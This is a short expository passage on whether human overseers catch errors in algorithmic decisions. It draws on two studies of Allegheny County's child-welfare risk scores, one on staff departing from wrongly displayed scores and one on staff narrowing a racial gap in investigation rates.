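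The best field evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some departures needed a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families.

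In a later study of the same county, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have made the investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 points. This shows that staff with independent information and real discretion can change an algorithm's effect on people, though a rule requiring only their approval would not guarantee that they do. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because that depends on which children were in danger.
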